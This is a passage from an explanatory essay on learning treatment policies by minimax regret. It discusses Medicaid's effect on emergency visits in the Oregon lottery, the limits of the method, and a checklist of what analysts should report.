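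Even with a positive π, her influence is very large. At λ = −1, raising her chance of selection from 1% to 2% lowers 1/m from 10 to 5. The same change for a person in whom the offer would cause a single visit raises 1/m by about 0.0001. She therefore outweighs about 50,000 such people, or about 900 if utility were 11 minus visits. Frequent past visitors are the most likely to make ten visits, so the analyst's handling of the zero could by itself raise their chance of selection. Until someone repeats the analysis with a different constant, the rules at λ = 1/2 deserve more confidence than those at 0 and below.

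### Whether fewer visits is the right aim

If the only aim is to reduce emergency visits, the best policy turns out to be offering health insurance to no one on a low income. This is a reason to doubt the aim, because insurance makes it cheaper to see a doctor, including in an emergency department, and some of the extra visits may be care that people needed and previously went without.

*Medicaid Increases Emergency-Department Use*, by Taubman, Allen and colleagues, also lists effects that the utility function leaves out. In the Oregon study, Medicaid coverage increased people's self-reported access to and use of primary care, as well as their use of prescription drugs and preventive care. These benefits would not have to be large to change the recommendation at λ = 1. If the offer causes about one extra visit for every 22 people, as in the rough calculation above, it is worthwhile if its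 other benefits to those 22 people together outweigh one visit.

An analyst who had only the survey data could have learned a different policy from the same lottery. Taubman and colleagues had earlier found no statistically significant effect of Medicaid on self-reported emergency visits, but visit-level records from emergency departments showed an increase.

Ben-Michael's outcome is best read as a stylised choice that lets him demonstrate the method on real data with a large randomised sample. His results are of little help in deciding who should get Medicaid.

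### Limits of the method

Because the program needs a finite list of outcome levels, an analyst studying earnings or blood pressure has to divide the scale into bins. The number of unknowns is the square of the number of bins, so 21 bins give 441. Too few bins can hide the answer. Khandamiryan and Semenova reanalysed an experiment with Jobs First, Connecticut's 1996 welfare reform, in which some women reduced their earnings to qualify for benefits. Earlier researchers could not tell whether these women had cut their earnings substantially or by only a few dollars, from just above the poverty line. With nine earnings bins, the largest lower bound was for women who would have had to cut their earnings by 20% to 40% of the poverty line, so the cuts were not trivial. For continuous outcomes, the problem becomes one of optimal transport, the mathematics of matching two distributions to minimise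 a cost function.

A second limitation is that the comparison is with an unattainable oracle. The separate programs work because the oracle chooses for each person independently, which the best policy in a restricted class cannot do. That policy might have to use the same cutoff for everyone, so the worst case for one person depends on what is worst for all the others.

If there are only a few alternatives, an analyst can avoid this problem by replacing the oracle in the bracket with each alternative in turn. For each one, she solves the program for each person and averages the results, then she takes the largest regret across the alternatives. In the trial example at λ = −1, suppose the only options are treating nobody, treating everybody and a coin flip. The coin flip's largest regret against the other two is 0.015, compared with 0.135 against the oracle. Treating everybody has a largest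 regret of 0.165 against its alternatives, and treating nobody has 0.24. The coin flip is still the minimax regret choice, but its largest regret is much smaller than against the oracle because the comparison no longer includes gains that no hospital could achieve.

A third limit is that the search for the best policy is not convex, so it may stop at a policy that is better than its neighbours but not the best in the class. This problem does not arise for the exact worst-case regret if each person's treatment probability can vary freely and λ is at most 1, but the correction for prediction errors introduces it. Suppose a trial treats half of its participants, and the software predicts that a treated participant has an 80% chance of no visits and a 20% chance of one. If she makes no visits, her corrected chances are 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.2 and 0.2 − 2 × 0.2 = −0.2. These average out over many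 participants, but the estimated regret now subtracts some curves that it should add, so it can have several low points. The same problem arises in policy classes where the treatment probability is a curved function of the adjustable weights. The usual remedy is to start the search from many policies and keep the best result, which makes a bad answer less likely but does not rule it out.

### What to report

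Readers can judge a policy chosen this way only if the analyst reports the following:

1. The outcome levels, the utility of each and any cap. If some utility is 0, the analyst should explain how the formula deals with it at λ of 0 or below and show the learned policy for at least one other constant.
2. The values of λ, and who chose them before seeing which policy each one favours.
3. The average outcome in natural units under each policy, such as visits per person. The trial determines this, and readers who reject the power formula will still want it.
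4. The value of "select nobody", "select everybody" and any other deterministic option, which needs no bounds at any λ.
5. For lotteries, both ends of the range of values as equally distributed equivalents, with confidence intervals.
6. The policy that regret is measured against. If it is the oracle, the analyst should add the regret against the options that were really available.
7. The shares helped and harmed in the worst case, so that people who know the treatment can say whether they are believable. For Oregon, these would show how many visits the offer must prevent for the regret to reach 0.37.
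8. The share of people whose best and second-best solutions are closer together than the likely prediction error, and the results for several amounts of smoothing, rescaled for each λ.
9. The class of policies, the number of starting points for the search, and how the chosen policy performs on participants whose data played no part in choosing it.
10. The learned policy in words, including how likely each kind of person is to get the treatment and whether a lottery is there out of fairness to people who would do worse or only because nobody knows who they are.
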